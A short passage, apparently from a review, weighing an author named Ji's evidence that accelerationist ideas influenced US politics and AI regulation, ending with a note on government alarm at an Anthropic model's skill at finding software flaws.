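Ji's evidence for influence is uneven. Vice President Vance has publicly expressed admiration for the ideas of Yarvin and his backer Peter Thiel, so those ideas have reached people in power. But technology companies had ordinary commercial reasons to oppose state laws, and the Senate removed the ten-year ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1. Ji also says that Musk is generally counted among the supporters of effective accelerationism, although Musk signed the pause letter. In a note, Ji records a setback for the accelerationists. After Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model on 7 April 2026, American agencies were so alarmed by its skill at finding flaws in software that they began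 to intervene.
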